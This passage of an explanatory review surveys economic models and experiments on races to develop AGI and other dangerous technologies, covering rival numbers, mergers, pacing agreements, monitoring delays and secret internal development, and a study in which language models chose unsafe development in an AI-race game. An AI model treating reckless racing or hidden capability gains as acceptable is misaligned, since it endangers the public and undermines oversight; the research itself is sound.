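| 6 | 29% | 3.5 | −17 | 26% |

The fourth column shows a firm's average payoff on the day AGI arrives, taken over winning, losing and disaster. It falls as rivals are added, partly because the danger rises, but mostly because each firm's chance of winning shrinks while every firm still suffers the full loss from a disaster.

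The critical market size in this example is three firms. With fewer than three, each firm gains on average when somebody reaches AGI. With more than three, each would rather nobody did, but they all race anyway. With four firms, for example, each expects to lose 7 after discounting if it races, while a firm that put everything into safety would expect to lose 21. The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* follows the same logic, but here it results from the number of firms.

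The cutoff in the example is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to each firm's loss from a disaster. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 100, even three firms would be too many.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they also lower the chance of disaster, given that AGI arrives, when the number of firms is below the cutoff, but raise it when the number is above. In the table, going from a tenth of the resources to the full amount lowers that chance from 24 to 21 percent with two firms, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it from 26 to 29 percent with six.

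The reason is the value of a firm's place in the race, which also drove Lee and Wilde's results. Below the cutoff, this value is positive, and extra resources raise it by bringing AGI closer, whoever builds it. A firm then has less to gain from finishing first itself, so it shifts towards safety. Above the cutoff, the value is negative, and extra resources bring the expected loss closer. A firm can come out ahead only by winning, so it shifts towards speed.

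According to UChicago Harris (2026), the paper finds that limits on computing power can backfire, especially when there are few firms, and Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But this finding is about how likely AGI is to end in disaster, not how soon. In the two-firm example, the extra resources that lower the danger by 3 points also cut the average wait from 42 years to less than five. Someone who values the lost years, or expects safety knowledge to improve during them, might still prefer the limit.

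An unusually careful newcomer can also make the race safer. UChicago Harris describes the paper's case for a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. If a public laboratory replaces one of the three firms in the example and spends only 10 percent of its resources on speed, the two private firms cut the share they spend on speed from 25 to 23 percent. The overall chance of disaster falls to 20.5 percent, slightly lower than if the two private firms had the whole pool.

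### When the least careful player sets the danger

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explossion might ignite the atmosphere. A single explosion would have been enough to do this, regardless of who caused it or who was winning the war.

In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest choice affects whether this happens. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete under Tullock's formula, with looseness in place of effort.

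A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions without adding any danger, so it does. In equilibrium all players therefore choose the same level, even if they value winning differently, and the player keenest to win determines which common levels can last. From that level, any further loosening adds danger for certain. As more players join, the harm a player expects from its own loosening no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the temptation to loosen still shrinks in proportion to (n − 1)/n².

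Suppose the chance of catastrophe, P, rises in proportion to looseness, and let v be the prize as a multiple of what a catastrophe costs a player. For the safest equilibrium, Polborn's first-order condition gives

P / (1 − P) = R × v × (n − 1)/n² / (1 + v/n)

The numerator is the gain from loosening precaution slightly, and the denominator is what a player loses in a catastrophe, including its expected share of the prize.

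This condition considers only small steps. When there are more than two players and the contest is decisive, a larger step can pay even if a small one does not, because a player that starts with a low chance of winning has to get clearly ahead before its odds improve much. Polborn's general condition for an equilibrium covers steps of any size, but the paper's numerical example uses only the first-order condition. Applying the general condition makes extra players less reassuring. For a prize worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, the chances of catastrophe are:

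| Players | (n − 1)/n² | R = 3, any step | R = 30, small steps only | R = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.3% | 35% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two is still the worst number of players. But with R at 30, where a player 1 percent looser than a single rival wins 57 percent of the time, going from two players to four hardly helps. The danger is also very large for such a small prize. If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe and the prize is 10, each of two players expects to lose 39, though each could have expected to gain almost 5 if both had been careful.

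Adding players reduces the risk only once there are at least two, because a lone developer has nobody to beat and takes no risk. Polborn's proof that two is the worst number also requires that the gain from winning be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is five times the loss and R is 1, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent with two players and 29 percent with three or four. The chance rises because, with a prize this large, much of what each player stands to lose is its own share of the prize, and that share shrinks as players join.

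The effect of adding a player also depends on how much that player values winning. When R is 3, a third player who values winning as much as the first two lowers the danger from 6.7 to 6.1 percent, but one who values it twice as much raises the danger to 11 percent.

The figures also assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium too for every player to be completely reckless, because one player's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one to coordinate on. That seems plausible for two governments that talk to each other, but less plausible for ten companies.

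Polborn contrasts this model with that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the first successful AI ends the race and only that team's safety counts. Which model fits AI better depends on whether several developers will operate dangerous systems at the same time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on the more advanced firm's capability. Their model has only two firms, but if the same assumption held with more, a newcomer that lagged behind would add danger only by making the leaders hurry.

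### When every developer adds to the danger

Danger may also add up across developers. In the earlier contest where each unit of effort added half a percentage point to the chance of an accident, two rivals put in 20 units each, and the chance is 20 percent. Four rivals put in only 15 units each, but the chance rises to 30 percent. Loury's race has the same pattern: as the number of firms grows, each firm spends less, but the discovery comes sooner.

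Gan also adds up the danger from each lab, but labs in his model bring their own computing power when they join. His main version scales the danger so that, at any given speed, the industry's total is the same however many labs there are. A lab that slows down alone therefore removes half as much danger as the whole industry would with two labs, but only a quarter as much with four. Each lab's hurdle for accepting another month of delay therefore rises as labs are added:

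| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Gan uses the scaling to isolate the effect of competition, but it implies that each lab's systems become less dangerous whenever another lab opens. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of danger. The part of the hurdle that comes from discounting and uncounted danger then stays at 0.75 percent. The contest part is proportional to (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of labs, times the prize's share of everything at stake. The first factor rises with N, but the prize's share falls from 60 percent with two labs to 50 with three and 43 with four, because each new lab adds its own business to what is at stake. The contest part is 6.8 percent with two labs, peaks at 7.5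 with three and falls to 7.2 with four.

A fourth lab would then make the others go slightly slower. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that each would put about 43 percent of its computing power into capability research instead of 50. The chance of catastrophe would still rise, to about 83 percent, because four labs would be running risks instead of three. Gan finds that this chance rises with every additional lab up to five, although he does not prove that it must.

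### Which assumptions decide the answer

This table compares two rivals with four in the examples above:

| Assumption | Version | What each rival does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, when the winner sets the danger | Fixed pool | Spends a larger share on speed | 21% → 27% |
| | Each newcomer brings its own | The same, but AGI takes 1.9 years instead of 3.7 | 21% → 27% |
| Who sets the danger | The winner (small model) | Takes less care | 20% → 27% |
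| | Everyone's effort added together | Does less, but the total rises | 20% → 30% |
| | The least careful, for a small prize (R = 3) | Takes more care | 6.7% → 5.3% |
| Share of its own danger that each lab counts (Gan) | Falls from a half to a quarter | Goes much faster | 53% → 81% |
| | Stays at a third | Is fastest with three labs | about 55% → 83% |

More rivals make the race safer in only one row of the table, where the least careful player determines the danger and the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. In several other rows, more rivals increase the danger, but the reasons differ, so a policy that works under one assumption may fail under another. For example, making each lab more careful does not help if the number of labs grows faster than their care.

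### What a merger argument would have to show

Suppose two AI companies ask to merge on the ground that fewer competitors would make the race safer. Their argument would need a model in which the merged firm keeps the resources of both. Gan's comparison of three labs with two is not such a model, because the third lab's computing power disappears with the lab. In the fixed-pool example, the merged firm does keep the combined resources. If two of the three firms merge, the new firm spends 19 percent of its resources on speed and the other firm spends 23 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 25 to 21 percent, and the average wait grows from 4 years to 4.9.

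The companies would also have to show that the danger does not come from the least careful developer. If it does, going from three developers to two can increase the danger, and the merger does not restrain a reckless developer outside it.

A merger can also reduce haste only if the rivals are rushing. In the earlier example based on the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each waited to learn from the other's release. If they merged, the new firm would release at once, exposing the public to a 60 percent chance that the system was unsafe.

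Even a firm with no rivals considers only its own profits and liability. Choi and colleagues show that such a firm's release timing matches society's interest only if the ratio of uncompensated harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of customers' gains to the firm's profit. If customers gain 50 for every 100 of profit and the firm is liable for 100, uncompensated harm would have to be 50. If uncompensated harm is larger, the firm still releases too readily, and customers may pay monopoly prices as well.

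Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-take-all race, so the number of rivals depends on the race's conditions. A merger that leaves the prize intact may make room for another team, which could undo the benefit of having fewer rivals. Finding more recklessness in crowded industries also would not prove that crowding caused it, because a large prize can both attract rivals and make them hurry.

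Finally, the companies would have to explain why an agreement would not work better. In Gan's model, two racing labs still face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while three labs under a common rule on research face 6 percent. An agreement to slow down also raises antitrust questions. But Gan notes that American guidance already judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. He suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

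## Letting rivals observe and respond to each other

An agreement to slow down does little unless each firm can see whether the others are keeping it. Most of the models so far leave this out, because each rival chooses once and can't react to the others. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares a research race to a running race in which running is painful. A runner who starts well behind may give up, expecting the leader to outrun any attempt to catch up, and the leader can then slow down.

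In models where rivals can respond to each other, economists treat a threat as credible only if the firm would still want to carry it out when the time came. They call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if all its threats meet this condition.

### When the follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* gives the starkest case. Two firms work on the same invention, and each becomes more likely to succeed as it gains experience. A firm working alone would make a profit, but if both stayed to the end, both would expect a loss. Suppose A starts a day before B. If neither quits, A will be the first to reach the point where it expects to break even by staying to the end against B. B still expects a loss at that point, so it quits. B can foresee this, so it never enters, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

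The argument requires that B can never overtake A in experience. If the research has two stages, B may finish the first stage by luck and become the favorite, so competing for a while can be worthwhile. B may also be able to catch up unseen. Suppose the prize is 100, and a firm can take one step a month for 5 or two steps for 15. Each firm learns of the other's progress only at the end of the month. The 1983 formulas then give this behavior:

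| Steps left (A, B) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | Takes two steps | Takes two steps |
| 3, 4 | Takes one step (43%) or two (57%) | Quits (89%) or takes two steps (11%) |
| 3, 5 or more | Takes one step | Quits |

When two firms are level with four steps to go, each spends 30 and expects a net gain of 20. A lone firm would take twice as long, spend 20 and keep 80. Once one firm is two steps ahead, it slows to the pace of a lone firm.

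If the firms could see each other's progress and adjust their pace twice as often, B would compete only when it was no more than half a step behind. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to end the race.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let rivals differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they work. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition otherwise affects its behavior only in the first stage. The firm that can ignore its rival may be the one farther from the finish. In an example Vickers works out, rivals take turns in quick succession. If progress grows with the square root of spending, both firms are equally patient, and firm A values the prize four times as much as firm B, then A can be almost twice as far from the finish as B and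 still make B give up.

### Effort is highest when rivals are close

Followers rarely give up completely when luck plays a large part. Vickers also solves a race with three steps, in which a firm's effort equals its chance per unit of time of completing the next one. With the prize set at 1, the efforts are:

| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
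| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A firm one step from finishing works about four times as hard when its rival is level as when its rival is two steps behind. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro also found, in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), that both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

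If speed comes at the expense of precaution, these results suggest that the danger is greatest when the leading firms are level and close to the finish. A secure lead removes the competitive reason to skimp on precaution, much as a larger lead makes the winner safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a leader that uses too much of its lead on precaution lets its rival back into the race, and even a secure leader has no reason to take harm to bystanders into account. A follower that can choose a riskier method may also do so instead of quitting.

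The prospect of a safe lead also makes firms compete harder earlier in the race. In the example with a prize of 100, two firms that are level with two steps left expect 35 each, while a firm one step ahead of its rival would expect 85. Taking the next step first is therefore worth 50, half the prize, so the firms will give up a great deal of precaution to do it.

### How far two firms push a dangerous technology

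In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms will stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. In their model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and immediately sees if the other stops. The disaster rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

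A firm that continues for another month raises all its later profits by some percentage, but it risks losing all of them in a disaster. It therefore continues as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the disaster rate. The interest rate doesn't affect this decision, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

Suppose two firms share a market of fixed size. If A has developed for a months and B for b months, A's share is given by the logit rule

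A's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.10 × (a − b)))

The disaster rate in each month is 0.005 times the number of months the leader has spent on development. Since the market is fixed, the firms gain nothing by advancing together. Together they do best by stopping immediately, which leaves each with half the market and no risk of disaster.

But when the firms are level, a month's lead raises a firm's share from 50 to about 52.5 percent, a proportional gain of 5 percent. The disaster rate reaches 5 percent a month in month 10. If A stops then, B sees it and no longer wants to continue. Each firm knows this, so both stop by month 10 at the latest.

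Fudenberg and Koh derive the lower bound by considering a firm whose rival has made no progress. That firm's proportional gain shrinks as its market share grows, and falls below the disaster rate after about 6.75 months. A more advanced rival would give the firm more reason to continue, so the last firm to stop continues for at least that long.

The monthly disaster rates add up to 0.0025 × T² by month T, so the chance of disaster is 11 percent at the lower bound and 22 percent at the upper bound.

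In this case both firms continue until month 10. A firm that stops a month earlier makes its rival stop at most a third of a month earlier, so it loses market share and gains little safety. If B stopped at month 5, A would continue until about month 8.3 and take 58 percent of the market, leaving B with 42 percent of a market that has a 16 percent chance of being destroyed. If B values later profits almost as much as earlier ones, it would rather continue until month 10 and have half of a market with a 22 percent chance of being destroyed.

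Fudenberg and Koh's examples use a disaster rate that grows exponentially, but their proofs also cover a rate that rises steadily, as it does here. In their examples of this kind of market, firms also stop together at the upper bound unless market shares respond very strongly to a lead.

Other versions of the case show what moves the upper bound:

| Change to the example | Joint optimum (month) | Upper bound (month) | Chance of disaster at upper bound |
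|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 22% |
| Disaster rate doubles | 0 | 5 | 12% |
| A lead affects shares twice as strongly | 0 | 20 | 63% |
| Each month of development also raises a firm's profits by 2% | 4 | 14 | 39% |

The race is safer when the technology is more dangerous, because the firms stop sooner. This assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the danger remains, a firm compares its gain with how much worse the danger will get, and a firm already facing severe danger has less to lose. Suppose the interest rate is 0.5 percent a month, and another month's development would raise profits by 5 percent and the permanent disaster rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster rate is 0.5 percent, the increase lowers the value of future profits by 9 percent, so the firm stops. If it is already 5 percent, the increase lowers that value by only 2 percent, so the firm continues.

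### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm gains little by stopping if its rival takes a long time to notice, because until then the rival keeps taking its customers and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. The disaster rate is 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent a year.

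If current profits are 1 a year, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.2. The value of stopping first depends on how long the rival takes to notice, on average:

| Average delay | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| One month | 9.1 |
| One year | 4.7 |
| Two years | 3.2 |
| 15 years | 1.2 |
| Rival never notices | 0.7 |

If the average delay is more than 15 years, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria. If the delay is shorter, a firm gains by stopping first when its rival would otherwise keep racing, so racing eventually ends in every equilibrium. The limit is this long because racing is extremely dangerous here. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to seven years.

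Even with a short delay, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, because the firm still developing gets slightly ahead before it learns that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, this incentive to keep developing shrinks as the delay gets shorter. If the delay is short enough, firms overrun the upper bound by an expected time that is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

### When a firm doubts that its rival would stop

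Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Suppose the average delay is two years and the other numbers are as before, with a disaster rate of 1. Their formulas divide trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Firms willing to stop may do so at once, or may race until disaster |
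| Above 17% | A firm may gain by stopping first, so an endless race becomes less likely |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. In the top zone, two firms that are both willing to stop become much less likely to race endlessly as trust grows. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing, the chance of an endless race is at most 4 percent.

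These thresholds are low because disaster is so likely. With a disaster rate of 0.6, the middle zone disappears, and firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless the chance that the rival is willing exceeds 38 percent. Firms therefore need more trust to stop a moderately dangerous race than an extremely dangerous one.

Faster news can make things worse when trust is low. With the earlier disaster rate of 1 and an 8.3 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, two willing firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the race ends in disaster. Below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that rested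 on trust, while still being too slow to make firms stop without that trust.

### Slowing down without stopping for good

AI developers can resume work after a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can therefore avoid it by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

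Suppose safety advances half as fast as a firm can at full speed. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 45 percent. Interest is 10 percent, and the disaster rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms can see everything at once, there are three possibilities:

- If the disaster rate is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. By advancing at half speed they give up profit growth of 2.5 percent a year, half of the 5 percent they gain when both go at full speed, and the danger they avoid is smaller than that.
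- Between 2.5 and 25 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria. A firm will pace if its rival does, but against a rival that always races it does better to race.
- Above 25 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 10 percent. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

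In the middle range, the threat of a race can sustain pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other has, and races after any breach. This threat weakens if a firm can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting firms develop systems internally and deploy them after a fixed delay, with rivals seeing a system only when it is deployed. With a delay of two years, a cheating firm gains a lead equal to one year's work at full speed before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead.

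In the example, their condition gives these limits:

| Disaster rate when technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | None |
| 5% | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 12 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Revealing internal progress before deployment is therefore most valuable when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organization METR, could provide this information. Having it would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger if there is any delay in deployment. The calculation also assumes that a system harms nobody until its owner deploys it. If internal systems are dangerous too, a secret race creates danger before rivals can respond.

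### Where information helps and where it hurts

Knowing a rival's position can calm a race or intensify it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, making capabilities public increases the danger only if the race is highly decisive. The race in the 1983 patent model is also highly decisive, but fast information about progress shortens it, because in that model a firm that learns it is behind can save money by quitting.

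Not knowing how close a rival is can also be dangerous. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same work, give the example of the Manhattan Project. The United States did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, and they consider this part of the reason the project put speed ahead of safety. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so learning that a rival has fallen behind does not always make the leader careful.

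Knowing whether a rival has slowed down is more reliably helpful than knowing who is ahead. It lets a firm stop without falling far behind, and it lets rivals punish cheating before the cheater has gained much. The main exception is when trust is low, because somewhat faster news then tempts each firm to wait for the other. An inspector who confirmed that each firm was keeping to an agreed pace, but didn't publish exactly how capable its systems were, could make a pause easier to sustain without showing close rivals how little it would take to get ahead.

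## Checking the predictions against experiments and real research races

Economists test race models in laboratories and against the records of real industries. In a laboratory, they can set the prize and the rules, pay participants based on performance, and compare participants' choices with the equilibrium the model predicts. Real races have larger prizes and expert competitors, but outsiders can rarely see what the rivals believed about each other. Most of the evidence concerns spending and effort, and only a few studies measure whether people take less care when they compete.

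### Overspending in laboratory contests

Millner and Pratt (1989) ran an early experiment on Tullock's contest, in which pairs of subjects competed for a prize worth 8. In the lottery form, the model predicts that each subject will spend 2, so that the pair spends half the prize. Subjects spent 2.24 on average, or 56 percent of the prize per pair. When R was 3, pairs spent 84 percent. Millner and Pratt compared this with the formula's 150 percent, but Baye and colleagues later put equilibrium spending close to 100 percent, so the subjects underspent by much less than the original comparison suggested.

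*Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* (Shogren and Baik, 1991) tested the lottery form again but gave subjects a table of the payoffs they could expect. Their spending then matched the theory, so some overspending may come from difficulty working out the odds.

Most later experiments found more overspending than Millner and Pratt did. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 Tullock contests and found that subjects in the median experiment spent 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount. In a lottery contest between two rivals, that would use up 86 percent of the prize instead of 50. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit the same data and report that overspending rises with the number of contestants. Crowded contests may therefore waste even more than the formula implies. With four rivals, equilibrium spending is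 already 75 percent of the prize, so overspending by a third would use up all of it.

Sheremeta's explanations for overspending include mistakes, misjudged probabilities, a wish to do better than others and the pleasure of winning. These have different implications for large races. Two subjects who each spend 43 competing for a prize of 100 behave as if winning were worth 172. If the extra 72 is the pleasure of winning and doesn't grow with the prize, it would hardly matter in a race for billions. But a wish to stay ahead of a particular rival might grow with the stakes.

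Contest models are better at predicting whether a change will raise or lower spending than how much rivals will spend relative to the prize. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that most predictions about direction hold, including the prediction that weaker rivals will be discouraged. Sheremeta noted in 2013 that the extra spending in a research race may also produce knowledge that benefits others.

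### Patent races in the laboratory

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's race model experimentally. The model predicts that rivals put in the most effort when they are level, and that leaders put in more than followers.

The subjects mostly did not follow this pattern. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a wide gap did not make the race resemble a monopoly. Rivals who were level did invest more near the finish, as the model predicts, but subjects generally invested more as they progressed, whatever their rival's position. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

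A newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, came closer to the prediction. Average effort was highest among players who were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players also invested more after gaining knowledge from a rival's research in the previous round. In Doraszelski's model, by contrast, a firm that can copy the finished discovery works less. The two results are compatible if knowledge gained from a rival during a race helps a player continue its own research, while copying at the end makes that research unnecessary.

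The two experiments only weakly support the idea that danger peaks when rivals are level and close to the finish. That idea also depends on players giving up precaution when they try harder, and neither experiment let players choose how much precaution to take.

### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, did include such a choice. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company.

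In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also paid 1.4 more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone farther won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

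The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe. Players who lost the race faced no setback, however many unsafe choices they had made.

If both players always chose safe development, each would expect 59. The other possibilities depend on the maximum risk:

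| Maximum risk of a setback | Each expects if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

(The last column starts from the second round.)

At the lowest level of risk, the players do slightly better if both are always unsafe, so unsafe play is not a failure of cooperation. At the other two levels, the pair does much worse if both are always unsafe. But if a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Safe play can therefore last only if players expect their rivals to respond to unsafe choices.

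The third column comes from an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more. This line of work began with *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). In their model, unsafe developers who work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time if nothing goes wrong. When the prize is large and close, two developers do better by both being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33 percent, but safe development spreads through the population only if that chance is above 78 percent.

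The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer takes the prize from a safe one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, and the prize is worth 100 per unit of time at the safe speed. A safe developer gets 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or 25 on average. An unsafe developer gets 150 against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one, or 112.5 on average before setbacks. The setback risk has to remove 78 percent of this to make the two choices equal. Han and colleagues warn that forcing everyone to be safe when the setback risk is below 33 percent would lower the developers' combined payoff.

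The three levels of risk in the experiment fall on different sides of these thresholds, yet participants behaved almost the same way at all three. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more safe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and unsafe play was significantly more common there than at the higher levels. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) Their evolutionary model fits the data only if players respond weakly to what each strategy earns.

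### What falling behind did

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. After a player had chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe play.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just been safe, each step by which a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses and being ahead goes with more unsafe play, possibly because players who like the unsafe option tend to get ahead by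 using it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at race position only after their original predictions had failed, and they present the results as exploratory.

The rules also give players who are behind a reason to be unsafe. A player too far behind to win cannot suffer a setback, so each unsafe choice earns an extra 1.4 at no risk. A company that can escape paying for an accident is in a similar position, but real companies that are behind can still cause accidents and be made to pay for them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the unsafe play comes from fear of falling behind and how much from the absence of risk for players who can no longer win.

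The experiment also does not show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant faced one rival for the same prize and there was no comparison group without competition. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, so the experiment left out the shared danger that is central to many models of the AI race.

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared people with and without competitors. Subjects decided how much evidence to gather before answering a question. Those who competed to answer first gathered less evidence and made more mistakes. This is direct evidence that competition can reduce care, though the only consequence of haste was a wrong answer.

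### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player AI race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time.

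People and models can have similar averages but behave differently. People varied widely at every level of risk, while most models used a narrow range of strategies. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did.

The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Some models may not have been following the game. In one check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report the same check for the seven models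 they compared with people.

In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, these results don't test the economic models' predictions about the number of rivals. They are evidence of how language models respond to a described race, but only weak evidence of how companies behave.

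### Haste in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides the most detailed field evidence on competition and care. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A team grows crystals of a protein, passes X-rays through them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit.

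In Hill and Stein's model, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's, extra work improves a project but gives rivals time to finish first. More important projects attract more teams, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

Researchers can check this using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit their structures. It records when a team collected its X-ray data and when the team deposited the finished structure. It also contains objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail in the X-ray data and how well the model fits data the team set aside for testing. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index.

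They could not observe how much competition each team expected. Instead, they estimated each project's potential from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They used these facts to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Then they compared projects near the top of this ranking, at the 90th percentile, with projects near the bottom, at the 10th. The last column below compares only projects led by the same scientist:

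| Outcome | High-potential compared with low-potential projects | Same comparison within one scientist's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a late-stage race with another team | about 10% instead of 6% | – |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.4 months shorter | 1.5 months shorter, not statistically significant |
| Quality index (standard deviations) | 0.67 lower | 0.49 lower |

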